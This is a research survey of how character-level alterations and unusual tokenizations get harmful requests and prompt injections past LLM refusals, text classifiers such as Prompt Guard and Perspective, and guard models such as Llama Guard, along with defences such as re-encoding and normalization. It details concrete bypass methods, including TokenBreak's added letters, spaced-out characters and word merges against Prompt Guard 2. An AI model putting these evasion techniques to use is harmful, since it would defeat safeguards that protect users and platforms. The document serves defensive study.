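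Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes research in which families of directions could control refusal.

A model can recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of a request with those at the end of the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it. At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that a model had answered resembled those for harmful requests it had refused, but at the end of the fixed tokens they resembled those for harmless requests. Leaving out the fixed tokens lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 96.0 to 58.9 percent.

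Some jailbreaks in that study weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. The researchers tested suffixes, persuasion and fixed templates, not fragmented words. Measuring both signals on fragmented requests would be a good test of the main explanation. If only the refusal signal fell, the model would have detected the harm and answered anyway, whereas a fall in both would mean it had failed to detect the harm.

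*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model can also recognize harm late in an answer. When researchers reinserted the chat marker for the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, the hidden state at that marker indicated harm more clearly the further the answer had gone.

### General damage and misread words

Changing safety-related words weakened refusals more than changing neutral ones, which suggests that unusual splits don't weaken refusal only by making models worse at everything. But no study described here measures understanding and refusal on the same splits of the same requests, so it is unknown how much more refusal weakens than understanding does.

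Searching also exaggerates the difference because it keeps only the changes that make a cooperative answer more likely. It can find a request that the model understands but doesn't refuse, even if unusual splits damage understanding and refusal equally on average.

Refusals seem to depend heavily on alarming words, whether or not the request is harmful. Li and colleagues ran their space search on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room. The search flipped 64 to 100 percent of the positive gaps on these prompts, depending on the model, about the same rate as on harmful requests. This fits the idea that models learn to refuse particular words, although on some models few of the harmless prompts had a positive gap.

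A model may also take a broken word for a typo and guess at an innocent meaning. In one example, Qwen-3-4B called the broken name of a toxic compound a possible typo and started a cooperative answer. It then worked out the right name and continued to discuss the compound.

The same model did better when it could reason before answering. In its reasoning, it wrote the compound's name normally, noted the danger and then refused. Across 200 altered requests, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 5.5 to 1.5 percent. This fits the main explanation, because the reasoning adds the familiar tokens to the model's context, but it also fits the typo explanation, because reasoning gives the model time to work out the word. Telling models without built-in reasoning to analyse each request first had mixed results. On 50 requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36 to 62 percent, while Llama's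 fell from 70 to 64 percent.

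## Small text classifiers and letters added to words

Many services run incoming text through a small classifier before a chat model or a person reads it. Altered characters can get text past these classifiers too, as researchers knew years before today's chat models. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven hate-speech detectors in *All You Need is "Love"*. Those that worked with whole words failed when the researchers added or removed spaces, while those that worked with characters held up much better.

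A word-based detector has a fixed list of known words and treats every other word as the same "unknown" item. It would treat "gar den" as two unknown words and "waterthegarden" as one, so its output depends on what it learned about unknown words in general. The character-based detectors used runs of one to five characters. The word "garden" contains five two-letter runs, and "gar den" keeps all of them except "rd".

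The researchers altered only the hateful texts in each test set. They either put a space at a random place inside each content word or removed all the spaces. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful texts that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. (LSTM and CNN+GRU are older types of neural network.)

| Detector | Original text | Spaces added | Spaces removed |
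|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Words, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (three versions) | 0.43–0.76 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.00 |

Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based ones on tweets, so some of the difference may come from the training data. The unknown-word problem is still the more likely cause, because it would produce exactly this pattern. When the researchers retrained the word-based detectors on randomly split words, the detectors' scores on text with added spaces came within 0.10 of the original scores. Retraining did not help when spaces were removed, because each comment becomes one long word that was not in the training data.

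The researchers' strongest attack removed all the spaces and added the word "love". It also worked on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Nine insulting sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 scored no higher than 0.37 after the change. Some simpler typos and added spaces that other researchers had used against Perspective in 2017 were much less effective by the time of this test, probably because Google had updated the service.

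### Fooling the classifier but not the reader

Getting past a classifier is only useful if the intended reader still understands the text. That reader is a person for spam and toxic comments, and a chat model for prompt injection. Removing every space makes a comment noticeably harder to read, but Gröndahl and colleagues argue that a person can still work it out, and that the writer mainly wants the message to reach the reader.

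*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) states that a prompt injection succeeds only if the classifier labels the prompt safe and the chat model still understands it well enough to act on it. Both models receive the same text, so the attacker needs a string that they handle differently. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection techniques, likewise attributes disguised instructions to a gap between what defences can inspect and what the model can read.

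The gap exists partly because the classifier is much smaller than the chat model. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the classifier Chester studied, has 86 million parameters in its larger version, while chat models have billions and can often reassemble a broken word. Their tokenizers usually differ too, so a change that breaks a word for the classifier may leave it whole for the chat model.

A chat model may understand an injected instruction but recognize it as an attack and ignore it. A complete demonstration therefore has to show that the classifier missed the instruction and that the chat model understood and followed it. Most published numbers cover only the classifier.

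### TokenBreak

Schulz and colleagues at the AI security vendor HiddenLayer developed TokenBreak, an attack that adds a single letter to the front of the words that most influence a classifier's verdict. The classifiers they tested use subword tokenizers, which usually split an altered word into smaller tokens rather than marking it "unknown", but those tokens may have little to do with the original word.

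In *The TokenBreak Attack*, a company post, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) describe how they found the attack. They wrote "finstructions" instead of "instructions" in a prompt injection, and a filter that normally caught the prompt let it through. They then tried the trick on many classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It worked on many of them, and the ones that resisted all used a Unigram tokenizer.

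The paper's mild example is "hidiot", which most people would read as "idiot" with a typo. BPE and WordPiece both split it into [hid, iot]. Unigram produces [h, idiot], for the same reason it kept "table" whole in the earlier example with an added s. A classifier that has learned to associate the token "idiot" with toxic comments can still use it after the Unigram split. With BPE or WordPiece, the classifier has to judge the comment from "hid", "iot" and the surrounding words.

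Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks and three tokenizers, on 1,000 samples each. These are the shares of detected samples that got past the classifier after the change:

| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09% | 11.90% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.28% | 78.93% | 0% |
| Toxicity | 25.26% | 76.05% | 0% |

Adding a letter to words made the WordPiece classifiers for spam and toxicity miss more than three-quarters of the samples they had caught before. The BPE classifiers did much better. The one for prompt injection still caught about 98 percent of the altered samples it had originally detected, though Evans and colleagues describe both BPE and WordPiece models as vulnerable.

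With BPE, the attack worked 12 times as often on toxicity classifiers as on prompt injection classifiers. This may be because a comment's toxicity often depends on a single insulting word, while an injected instruction contains several suspicious words and phrases. But the classifiers also differ in their training data, so the table doesn't show whether this is the reason.

### How much of the difference comes from the tokenizer

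According to the post, a classifier's model family is enough to predict whether TokenBreak works on it. BERT and DistilBERT models use WordPiece, RoBERTa models use BPE, and DeBERTa-v2 and v3 models use Unigram. Because the tokenizer varies with the model family, it is harder to identify why some classifiers resist the attack. DeBERTa differs from BERT in its tokenizer, design and pretraining, and any of these could make it more robust.

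With only one classifier for each combination of task and tokenizer, the results can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would train the same model on the same examples several times, with different tokenizers. Schulz and colleagues did put a Unigram tokenizer in front of vulnerable classifiers, which gives more direct evidence about the cause.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) gives some independent support for the role of the tokenizer. It covers embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Replacing one character changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting a whole word, because the tokenizer had to split the altered word again. Across nine models, the effect of character changes varied by 14.2 percent (the standard deviation relative to the mean). It varied by only 5.6 percent among models that shared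 the tokenizer of MiniLM, a small embedding model, and by 8.6 percent among those with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer.

Models that share a tokenizer often share a design too, so this comparison has some of the same weakness. The paper also reports that a model that reads single characters is robust to character changes, which agrees with the much older result for hate-speech detectors. In both cases, altering one character can't affect how the program divides the rest of the word.

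### What the zeros for Unigram leave out

The Unigram classifier for prompt injection detected only 35.6 percent of unaltered injections. TokenBreak's zero percent success rate against it therefore means that none of the roughly 356 detected samples got through after being altered, while about 644 others had got through without any change. A classifier that caught 95 percent of unaltered injections, but missed 11.9 percent of those after TokenBreak altered them, would still catch about 84 percent of all injections, more than twice as many as the Unigram classifier.

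A low detection rate can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. If the classifier flags only the most obvious injections, those samples may contain so many warning signs that breaking up one or two words isn't enough to change the result. The less obvious injections, which might be easier to disguise, aren't counted because the classifier already missed them.

The larger limit is that TokenBreak uses the kind of change that Unigram handles best. In "hidiot", the letters of "idiot" are still next to each other, so the tokenizer can recover the whole word if its probability is high enough. The hyphen in "id-iot" separates those letters, so no tokenizer can produce the token "idiot" unless the program removes the hyphen first. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about spaces, hyphens or other symbols inside a word, and tests on Meta's classifiers show that such changes can work.

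### Two generations of Prompt Guard

Meta released the first Prompt Guard with its Llama 3.1 models. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual model that uses a Unigram tokenizer. In *Bypassing Meta's Llama Classifier*, researchers at Robust Intelligence, a security company now part of Cisco, put a space between all the characters of each prompt and removed the punctuation. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 harmful prompts in their test before the change and one afterwards.

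The researchers got the idea for the attack by comparing Prompt Guard with mDeBERTa, the model it was fine-tuned from. Both models convert each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Fine-tuning had changed the embeddings of single letters less than most others. The researchers inferred that Prompt Guard had learned little about text written in single letters, and the attack worked as they expected.

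Their explanation is plausible but not proven. Fine-tuning also changes the layers after the embeddings, and a model could learn to combine letters there. A simpler possible explanation is that the training data contained few spaced-out attacks, so the classifier did not learn to label such text as malicious.

In the 450-prompt test, the researchers counted a prompt as detected if Prompt Guard labelled it either an injection or a jailbreak. Meta later dropped the injection label because it was too broad to be useful. In Meta's own tests, the first Prompt Guard found only 21.2 percent of attacks when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless prompts. The classifier apparently got a perfect score before the prompts were spaced out because it flagged text very readily, which makes its near-total failure on the spaced-out versions more striking.

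The researchers say chat models understand the spaced-out prompts, but their post supports this with examples rather than a success rate. The post also reports that Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* now advises developers to switch to Prompt Guard 2.

The model card for the new version, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, lists a modified tokenizer meant to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. Chester found from the tokenizer's settings that it was still Unigram but now deleted all spaces before splitting the text. "Hi there" and "h i t h e r e" both become "hithere", so the attack on the first version no longer changes the tokens.

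Gröndahl and colleagues had tried the same defence on their character-based detectors, where it lowered F1 by at most 0.03. In a classifier with longer tokens, it can also merge separate words, because there are no spaces to mark where words begin and end. For example, "no table" becomes "notable". Suppose, for illustration, that the tokens have probabilities of 0.002 for "no", 0.0001 for "table" and 0.00001 for "notable". The two-token split then has a probability of 0.0000002, 50 times lower than the single token, so Unigram selects "notable". Unigram often produces longer tokens because every extra token multiplies the total by another small probability.

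The real tokenizer makes this kind of mistake even on ordinary text. In one of Chester's examples, "and refuse" was split into "andre" and "fuse". An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately by choosing which word comes before a suspicious one. Chester used a tool that shows how much each token contributes to the classifier's verdict, then looked for words that would merge with the most important tokens. In one prompt, "put instructions" became "putin", "struction" and "s".

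Most open chat models use BPE and keep the spaces, so they receive these prompts as separate, ordinary words. Prompt Guard 2 gave one altered prompt an 82 percent chance of being safe, but Qwen 2.5 still treated it as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Prompt Guard 2 gave another prompt, with several added words, a 99 percent chance of being safe.

### How strong the evidence against Prompt Guard 2 is

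Chester's post shows that a Unigram classifier can be fooled, but it describes only a handful of prompts and gives no success rate over a larger set. Chester also says the method isn't guaranteed to produce a prompt that the chat model will accept and understand.

Some of the prompts changed more than the token boundaries. The prompt that Qwen followed also replaced "previous", one of the two words that had contributed most to the classifier's verdict. The classifier might have missed the new wording even if its tokenizer had split every word correctly.

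Chester's earlier test with hyphens has a similar problem, because the hyphenated prompt also left out a second sentence that insisted on obedience. Prompt Guard 2 gave the original prompt a 99.7 percent chance of being malicious and the hyphenated version a 98.9 percent chance of being safe. Chester then tried a longer hyphenated prompt that ended with an openly violent demand, and the classifier gave it a 99.7 percent chance of being safe. The missing sentence can't explain that result, so the hyphens probably account for much of the effect.

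Hyphens might be less useful in practice. Chester expects companies to use Prompt Guard 2 mainly in front of small models that they run themselves, and these models may struggle to reassemble the broken words. A large model such as OpenAI's o3 can reassemble them easily but also has stronger defenses of its own. Chester therefore switched from hyphens to adding whole words, which a small model can read without reassembling anything.

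Schulz and colleagues object that changes of this kind often produce text that a chat model can't fully understand. The HiddenLayer post offers little evidence on this point. It describes three examples in which a classifier with a BPE tokenizer caught the original prompt but missed the altered one, and the chat model handled both versions in the same way. HiddenLayer concedes that the chat model didn't produce anything undesirable in these examples, so they show that the model understood the altered prompts, but not that TokenBreak led to a successful injection.

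The post also recommends a HiddenLayer product that identifies a model's family, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim that family predicts vulnerability. The figures may still be right, but no one appears to have published an independent repeat of the nine-classifier test. Meta warns in the model card for Prompt Guard 2 that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past it. Meta also reports that the new version detects 97.5 percent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but gives no separate result for fragmented text.

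### Later tests of altered characters

The most detailed later test is in *Antares-Smaug*, where Khan and P (2026) attacked several versions of Laya, an open classifier with a different job. Laya reads a text and picks one of several options, such as the right category for a support ticket. It is a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that uses a BPE tokenizer. The researchers made each change to 566 short texts and counted how many correct answers the model lost.

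The researchers' own fine-tuned version answered 87.1 percent of the unaltered questions correctly. Typos, capital letters, look-alike letters and scattered invisible characters turned an average of 19.1 percent of those correct answers wrong. Adding an invisible character after every visible one turned 72 percent of them wrong, even though a person would see no difference in the text.

Khan and P found that the loss grew with the number of tokens, which is consistent with fragmentation causing it. Some of the loss may also have come from altered texts that no longer fit within Laya's limit of 512 tokens, which includes the question and the options.

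Their comparison of two fine-tuned versions is more informative about prompt injection. One was trained on 109 examples of text that tries to dictate the answer, and the other on 761 more. The additional examples reduced the success of newly worded injections from 36.3 to 3.1 percent. But under a set of Unicode changes, the two versions lost 34.9 and 35.3 percent of their correct answers, so learning to resist injections in ordinary spelling apparently didn't help the model with altered characters.

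These results come from artificial texts that a language model labeled. They also come from a single underlying model, so they don't allow a comparison of tokenizers. Putting a text in the wrong category is also a different kind of error from missing an attack. A filter that gives unpredictable answers on altered text might raise false alarms as often as it misses attacks.

BERT-family detectors did badly against TokenBreak but can do well against other changes. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) combined look-alike letters, invisible characters and added punctuation or emoji in prompt injections, and the detectors still classified the prompts almost perfectly. A likely reason for the difference is that TokenBreak searches for changes that alter a particular classifier's verdict, whereas this study combined a fixed set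 of changes.

Mashaido and Das nevertheless consider the detectors fragile, because the internal representations of some altered prompts lay very close to those of clean ones. That closeness isn't necessarily a fault, since a good detector should represent an altered prompt and its original similarly if they have the same meaning. It would be a problem for a detector that relies on spotting the alteration.

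Research on the failures of commercial moderation services remains limited, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five such services from companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested Perspective again, using typos, digits in place of letters, underscores and invisible spaces inside the most toxic words. For some of the altered text, Perspective returned no toxicity score, only a message that it needed more training data for the language. Unlike a low score, this leaves the website to decide whether to publish a comment that its filter couldn't rate.

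Perspective API will remain in service only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Websites that depend on it will need another filter, and there seems to be little public evidence about how most of the alternatives handle altered words.

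## Guard models built from language models

A guard model usually has billions of parameters, so it should be better than a small text classifier at recognizing a word that has been broken up. It may also share the chat model's weakness, because its fine-tuning covers far less text than its pretraining. The evidence is mixed. Llama Guard missed more harmful requests when researchers retokenized them, but Llama Guard 3 stopped most attacks that relied on random misspellings.

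### How a guard model reaches a verdict

The guard model receives written safety guidelines followed by the prompt or response it has to check. Its answer begins with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and software compares the logits for the two words. Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025), in *Emoji Attack*, convert these logits into a probability with the softmax function:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

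Here $z_u$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $z_s$ the logit for "safe". If $z_u$ is 5 and $z_s$ is 3, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. If an unusual split lowers $z_u$ to 2, the probability falls to 0.27.

Geh and colleagues counted a request as detected if this probability was above 0.5, which means the "unsafe" logit had to be higher than the "safe" logit. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between the two, much like the logit gap in a chat model. But a guard model gives its verdict in its first word, whereas a chat model can still refuse after a cooperative first word.

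General-purpose models can also act as guard models by writing a score. Wei and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude rate responses from 1 to 10, and treated a score of 5 or more as "unsafe".

### When one token sequence reaches both models

Developers often build a guard model from the same family as a chat model. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), Llama Guard 2 comes from Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen3Guard uses the Qwen3 architecture. Fine-tuning normally keeps the original vocabulary because the model has learned a separate embedding for each token ID.

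Suppose the token numbers for [peng, uin] are 512 and 87. A guard model with the same vocabulary as the chat model receives "penguin" in the same unusual split. If the guard model has a different vocabulary, those numbers would stand for unrelated text, so the software would have to convert them back to text first, and the guard model's tokenizer would then produce its own canonical split.

A guard model that shares the chat model's tokenizer can receive the same non-canonical tokenization, but only if the software passes it the token IDs. If the software passes text instead, the guard model checks the canonical tokenization even when the chat model receives a different one. Inserted characters reach both models either way because they are part of the text.

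Few users of a hosted service could choose the tokens for the chat model or the guard model. As *AdversariaLLM* points out, chat services also control how they combine a user's messages into one string before tokenizing it. An attacker would find it even harder to get a chosen split to a guard model that checks the chat model's answer, because chat models usually write canonical tokens even after a retokenized request.

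### Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on retokenized requests

Geh and colleagues tested the guard models on the splits their search had found for the chat models, using Llama 3's splits for Llama Guard and Gemma 2's for ShieldGemma. They didn't search for splits that would fool the guard models, because an attacker also needs the chat model to answer. The table shows how many harmful requests each guard model missed, calculated from the published percentages.

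| Guard model | Set of requests | Missed, canonical | Missed, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AdvBench (520) | 17 (3.27%) | 84 (16.15%) |
| Llama Guard | Malicious (100) | 9 (9.00%) | 16 (16.00%) |
| Llama Guard | Masterkey (45) | 15 (33.33%) | 25 (55.56%) |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench (520) | 277 (53.27%) | 329 (63.27%) |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious (100) | 79 (79.00%) | 86 (86.00%) |
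| ShieldGemma | Masterkey (45) | 36 (80.00%) | 39 (86.67%) |

The AdvBench result for Llama Guard is the strongest, because the model missed 67 more of the 520 requests under attack. The highest percentage, on Masterkey, comes from only 45 requests, and Llama Guard missed a third of those without any attack. The difference on Malicious is seven requests, so chance could explain more of it.

ShieldGemma's results are harder to interpret because it caught fewer than half of the plain requests, so it had much less protection to lose. It no longer caught at least 21 percent of the AdvBench requests it had caught before, compared with 13 percent for Llama Guard. On Masterkey, it had caught only nine requests and lost three of them.

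Retokenization got more requests past Llama Guard than GCG, AutoDAN or FFA did on all three sets. FFA, which puts the request in a fixed template, got only one of the 520 AdvBench requests through. Llama Guard seems to flag the template itself, whatever the question. In a test with 100 harmless questions, it flagged 2 percent in their plain form and 95 percent in FFA's template. Geh and colleagues suspect that it learned to do this because its training included known jailbreaks.

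Retokenizing the harmless questions raised Llama Guard's false alarm rate only from 2 to 3 percent, a smaller increase than added text caused. Combining AutoDAN with retokenization got the most AdvBench requests past Llama Guard, 24.81 percent, but on Masterkey the combination got fewer past than retokenization alone.

### Splitting words with spaces

Wei and colleagues use the term "token segmentation bias" for cases where a guard model's verdict changes because a word is split into different tokens. They tested for it by inserting a space in the middle of words.

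The first test used 402 offensive phrases, most of them two or three words long. Four open guard models (Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, ShieldLM and WildGuard) labelled each phrase before and after its words were split. Splitting the words reduced the share labelled "unsafe" by 12 percent on average.

A larger test used 1,432 harmful responses, from a few words to more than 800 words long. These are the shares that each model labelled "unsafe":

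| Model | Original words | Split words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The average detection rate for harmful responses across the four open guard models fell from 83.0 to 59.6 percent. WildGuard had the highest rate of the four before the change, but its rate fell by 32 points. Good detection on ordinary text therefore does not reliably predict how well a guard model handles split words.

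None of the commercial models detected fewer harmful texts after the change, and GPT-3.5 detected many more. Wei and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on similar data. They also gave scores instead of a one-word verdict, and they may be better at reading broken words. Every text in the test was harmful, so the results can't show whether GPT-3.5 recognized more of the harm or just flagged texts for their odd spelling.

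To study the cause, Wei and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between each word before and after the split. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. Splits that lowered the similarity more also tended to lower Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe" more. Using this measure to choose where to put the space reduced detection by a further 4 percent.

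This supports the idea that a split matters more when it changes a word's representation more. It is weaker evidence about token boundaries, because the embedding model has its own tokenizer and the added space also changes the spelling.

An attacker usually can't edit a response before a guard model checks it, so the chat model has to write the altered words itself. Wei and colleagues had the chat model do this with emojis, which carry their own meaning. The emojis lowered detection by most of the guard models they tested, but the effect was less consistent on commercial ones.

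### Llama Guard 3 in front of a chat model

Li and colleagues put the eight-billion-parameter guard model Llama Guard 3 in front of two chat models and returned a standard refusal whenever the guard flagged the input. They then repeated their attack on this system, trying up to 200 randomly altered versions of each of 200 HarmBench requests.

| Chat model | Attack success without guard | With guard | Over-refusal without guard | With guard |
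|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 12.0% |

The attack success rates count partly harmful answers as successes. Over-refusal rose only slightly, by two of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts for each chat model. But those prompts had normal spelling, so the test doesn't show how often the guard would block a harmless message full of typos.

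The guard's benefit doesn't seem to depend on which model judged the answers. Three judge models each rated 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B without the guard and 50 with it. Depending on the judge, attack success was 34 to 48 percent without the guard and 8 to 16 percent with it.

Llama Guard 3 flagged about 95 percent of 40,530 inputs. Since 200 versions of 200 requests make 40,000, it apparently checked every altered version, along with a few hundred other prompts. A 5 percent miss rate sounds low, but it adds up over repeated attempts. If every version had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 200 would pass is

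$$1 - 0.95^{200} \approx 0.99997$$

Nearly every request would then get past the guard at least once. Attack success was only 7 to 10 percent, so the guard's misses must have been concentrated on certain requests, or the chat models must have refused most of the versions that got through, or both.

The search for well-placed spaces also failed with the guard in place. It flipped the logit gap on none of the refused requests, compared with 65 percent for Llama and 94 percent for Mistral without the guard. However, Li and colleagues designed the search to change the chat model's first word, not the guard's verdict.

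The study presents these results as a reference point, because it mainly compares ways of training the chat model. A guard of this size also roughly doubles the number of parameters a service has to run.

### Why the results can both hold

Geh and colleagues counted the requests that the guard model missed, whereas Li and colleagues counted harmful answers from the guard and chat model together. On AdvBench, 23.7 percent of Llama 3's responses to retokenized requests received the highest harmfulness rating, and Llama Guard missed 16.15 percent of the requests. If these two outcomes were independent, about 4 percent of requests would both get past Llama Guard and draw a response with the highest rating. The true figure could be higher, because the same retokenization may weaken both models.

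Random misspellings change the visible text, and a guard model may have learned to treat odd text as a warning sign. Retokenizing a request leaves its spelling unchanged and, judging by the harmless questions, causes few extra alarms. The guard model's training data is also unlikely to have included such tokenizations.

Geh and colleagues optimized the splits for the chat model, and Li and colleagues altered the requests at random, so neither attack used the guard model's probabilities. An attacker with the guard model's weights could search for an input that the guard is likely to label "safe" and the chat model is likely to comply with. Both studies therefore probably understate what such an attacker could do.

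Differences between versions may explain part of the contrast with Wei and colleagues, who tested the first two Llama Guards, but are less useful for explaining the retokenization results. Geh and colleagues cite the paper on the original Llama Guard, which Meta built on Llama 2, but say the guard they tested shares a tokenizer with Llama 3. This suggests they tested a later version, possibly the one Li and colleagues used.

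Llama Guard's miss rate also depends on the choice of requests. On plain, canonical requests, it ranged from 3 percent on AdvBench to 33 percent on Masterkey, a larger difference than retokenization caused on any of the three sets. A fair comparison would give one guard model the same requests in canonical, retokenized and misspelled form.

### Tests of newer guard models

Guard models also vary widely in how well they detect other jailbreaks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,445 prompts from 12 attack categories. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3 percent correctly, followed by WildGuard-7B with 82.8 percent and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B with 81.0 percent. The Llama Guard models detected only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of the harmful prompts, although they classified 97 to 99 percent of the harmless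 ones correctly.

Those detection rates are far below the 95 percent of inputs that Llama Guard 3 flagged in Li and colleagues' tests, probably because misspelling a HarmBench request leaves its purpose fairly obvious, while many jailbreaks disguise it. Llama Guard 3's success against misspellings may therefore not carry over to other attacks. WildGuard's high score also doesn't show that it can handle fragmented text, given how much its performance dropped when Wei and colleagues split words.

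Altered text can also increase false alarms. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 models as moderators of Chinese text with altered characters. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, and the share of benign texts wrongly flagged as harmful rose by 5.6 points.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a similar problem in a guard model trained on disguised text. The model wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 harmless Russian requests with ordinary spelling (1.6 percent) and 500 of 3,599 harmless altered ones (13.9 percent). Each type of alteration raised the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed harmful requests, or both.

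One type of alteration imitated text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. An earlier build of the guard model missed 67.5 percent of harmful requests altered this way, partly because its training examples replaced a few letters differently than the test examples did. After the developers corrected the training examples and adjusted the mix of altered text, the miss rate fell to 12.5 percent. The builds also differed in other ways, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement. Over several rounds of training, reducing missed requests for a type of alteration repeatedly increased false alarms on it, or vice versa.

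## Checking and normalizing input before the model reads it

A service can check or change a request before the chat model reads it. This needs no retraining, and most of the steps take little compute. Decoding the input to text and re-encoding it removes a token split the attacker chose, but does not remove inserted characters. Other steps deal with swapped letters, ciphers or letters added to words, but spaces inside words are the hardest change to undo.

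### Re-encoding submitted tokens

A service that accepts only text already blocks retokenization. A service that accepts token numbers can get the same protection by decoding them to text and running its tokenizer on the result. For example, the sequence [peng, uin] becomes "penguin" and then [p, enguin]. The model then receives the same tokens as it would for the plain request, so it should refuse just as often.

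Geh and colleagues write that re-encoding solves the problem completely if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that converting between tokens and text loses no information. They object that most tokenizers in use are not bijective. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

These duplicates don't let an attacker get past re-encoding. Tokens 330 and 235317 decode to the same letter, and the tokenizer then encodes the resulting text in its usual way. Decoding would map many sequences to one text even if the vocabulary had no duplicates, since [peng, uin] and [p, enguin] both spell "penguin". The defence works because decoding discards the attacker's choice of tokens. It also discards the choices of users who have a good reason to pick particular tokens, such as a researcher who wants to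 fine-tune a model on unusual splits.

The large pair counts also make duplicates look more common than they probably are. Llama 3's vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens, but a group of $n$ tokens that decode to the same string produces $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A single group of 787 tokens would account for 309,291 of Llama 3's pairs. Such a group may well exist, because tokenizers that start from bytes have tokens for parts of characters, and software usually shows each of these parts, decoded alone, as the same replacement symbol. If the service decodes the whole sequence together, the parts join into real characters, and only parts that don't complete a character are lost.

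A service could reject any sequence that fails the round-trip test instead of re-encoding it. That would block some honest users, because models sometimes generate non-canonical tokens themselves and a saved conversation may contain them. Re-encoding corrects those tokens without rejecting anything.

Neither checking nor normalizing protects an open model on someone's own computer, because the user can skip both steps. Inserted characters also get through both, since text with an added space, such as "gar den", still has canonical tokens.

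### Undoing changes to the text

Normalization tries to restore the original spelling. A program might make all letters lower case and replace digits inside words with the letters they resemble, so that "gArDen" and "g4rden" both become "garden". Li and colleagues tested this step on altered requests that had flipped the logit gap. These are the shares for which normalization restored the refusal:

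| Model | Digits for letters | Random capitals | Spaces inside words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33% | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |

Normalization worked for most requests with digits or capitals, but for spaces it failed completely on four of the five models. Llama's results for digits and for spaces, and Gemma's 33 percent, are each based on three or fewer requests. Gemma's figure is presumably one request out of three.

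Even digits that replace letters are not always easy to convert back. In a common version of this substitution, 1 stands for both i and l, so a program that always replaces 1 with i turns "p1ant" into "piant". The program also has to leave real numbers alone. Converting text to lower case is simple, but it also removes ordinary capitals, which changes the tokens of names and can break computer code.

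Inserted spaces are harder to correct than substituted characters because nearly every text needs spaces. The 4 in "g4rden" is clearly out of place, but the space in "gar den" looks like any other. A program could join two pieces whenever they form a dictionary word, but it would then change "a part of the garden" to "apart of the garden". If it joined pieces only when one of them isn't a word, it would miss "gar den", because "gar" (a fish) and "den" are both words. Technical terms and names, which often matter most in a harmful request, may not be in the dictionary.

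Deleting every space, as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 does, avoids having to choose which spaces to remove. A classifier can check a copy of the text without spaces while the chat model receives the original, but this protects only the classifier. To restore the chat model's own refusals, the service has to give it the corrected text, so any mistakes in the correction affect its answers.

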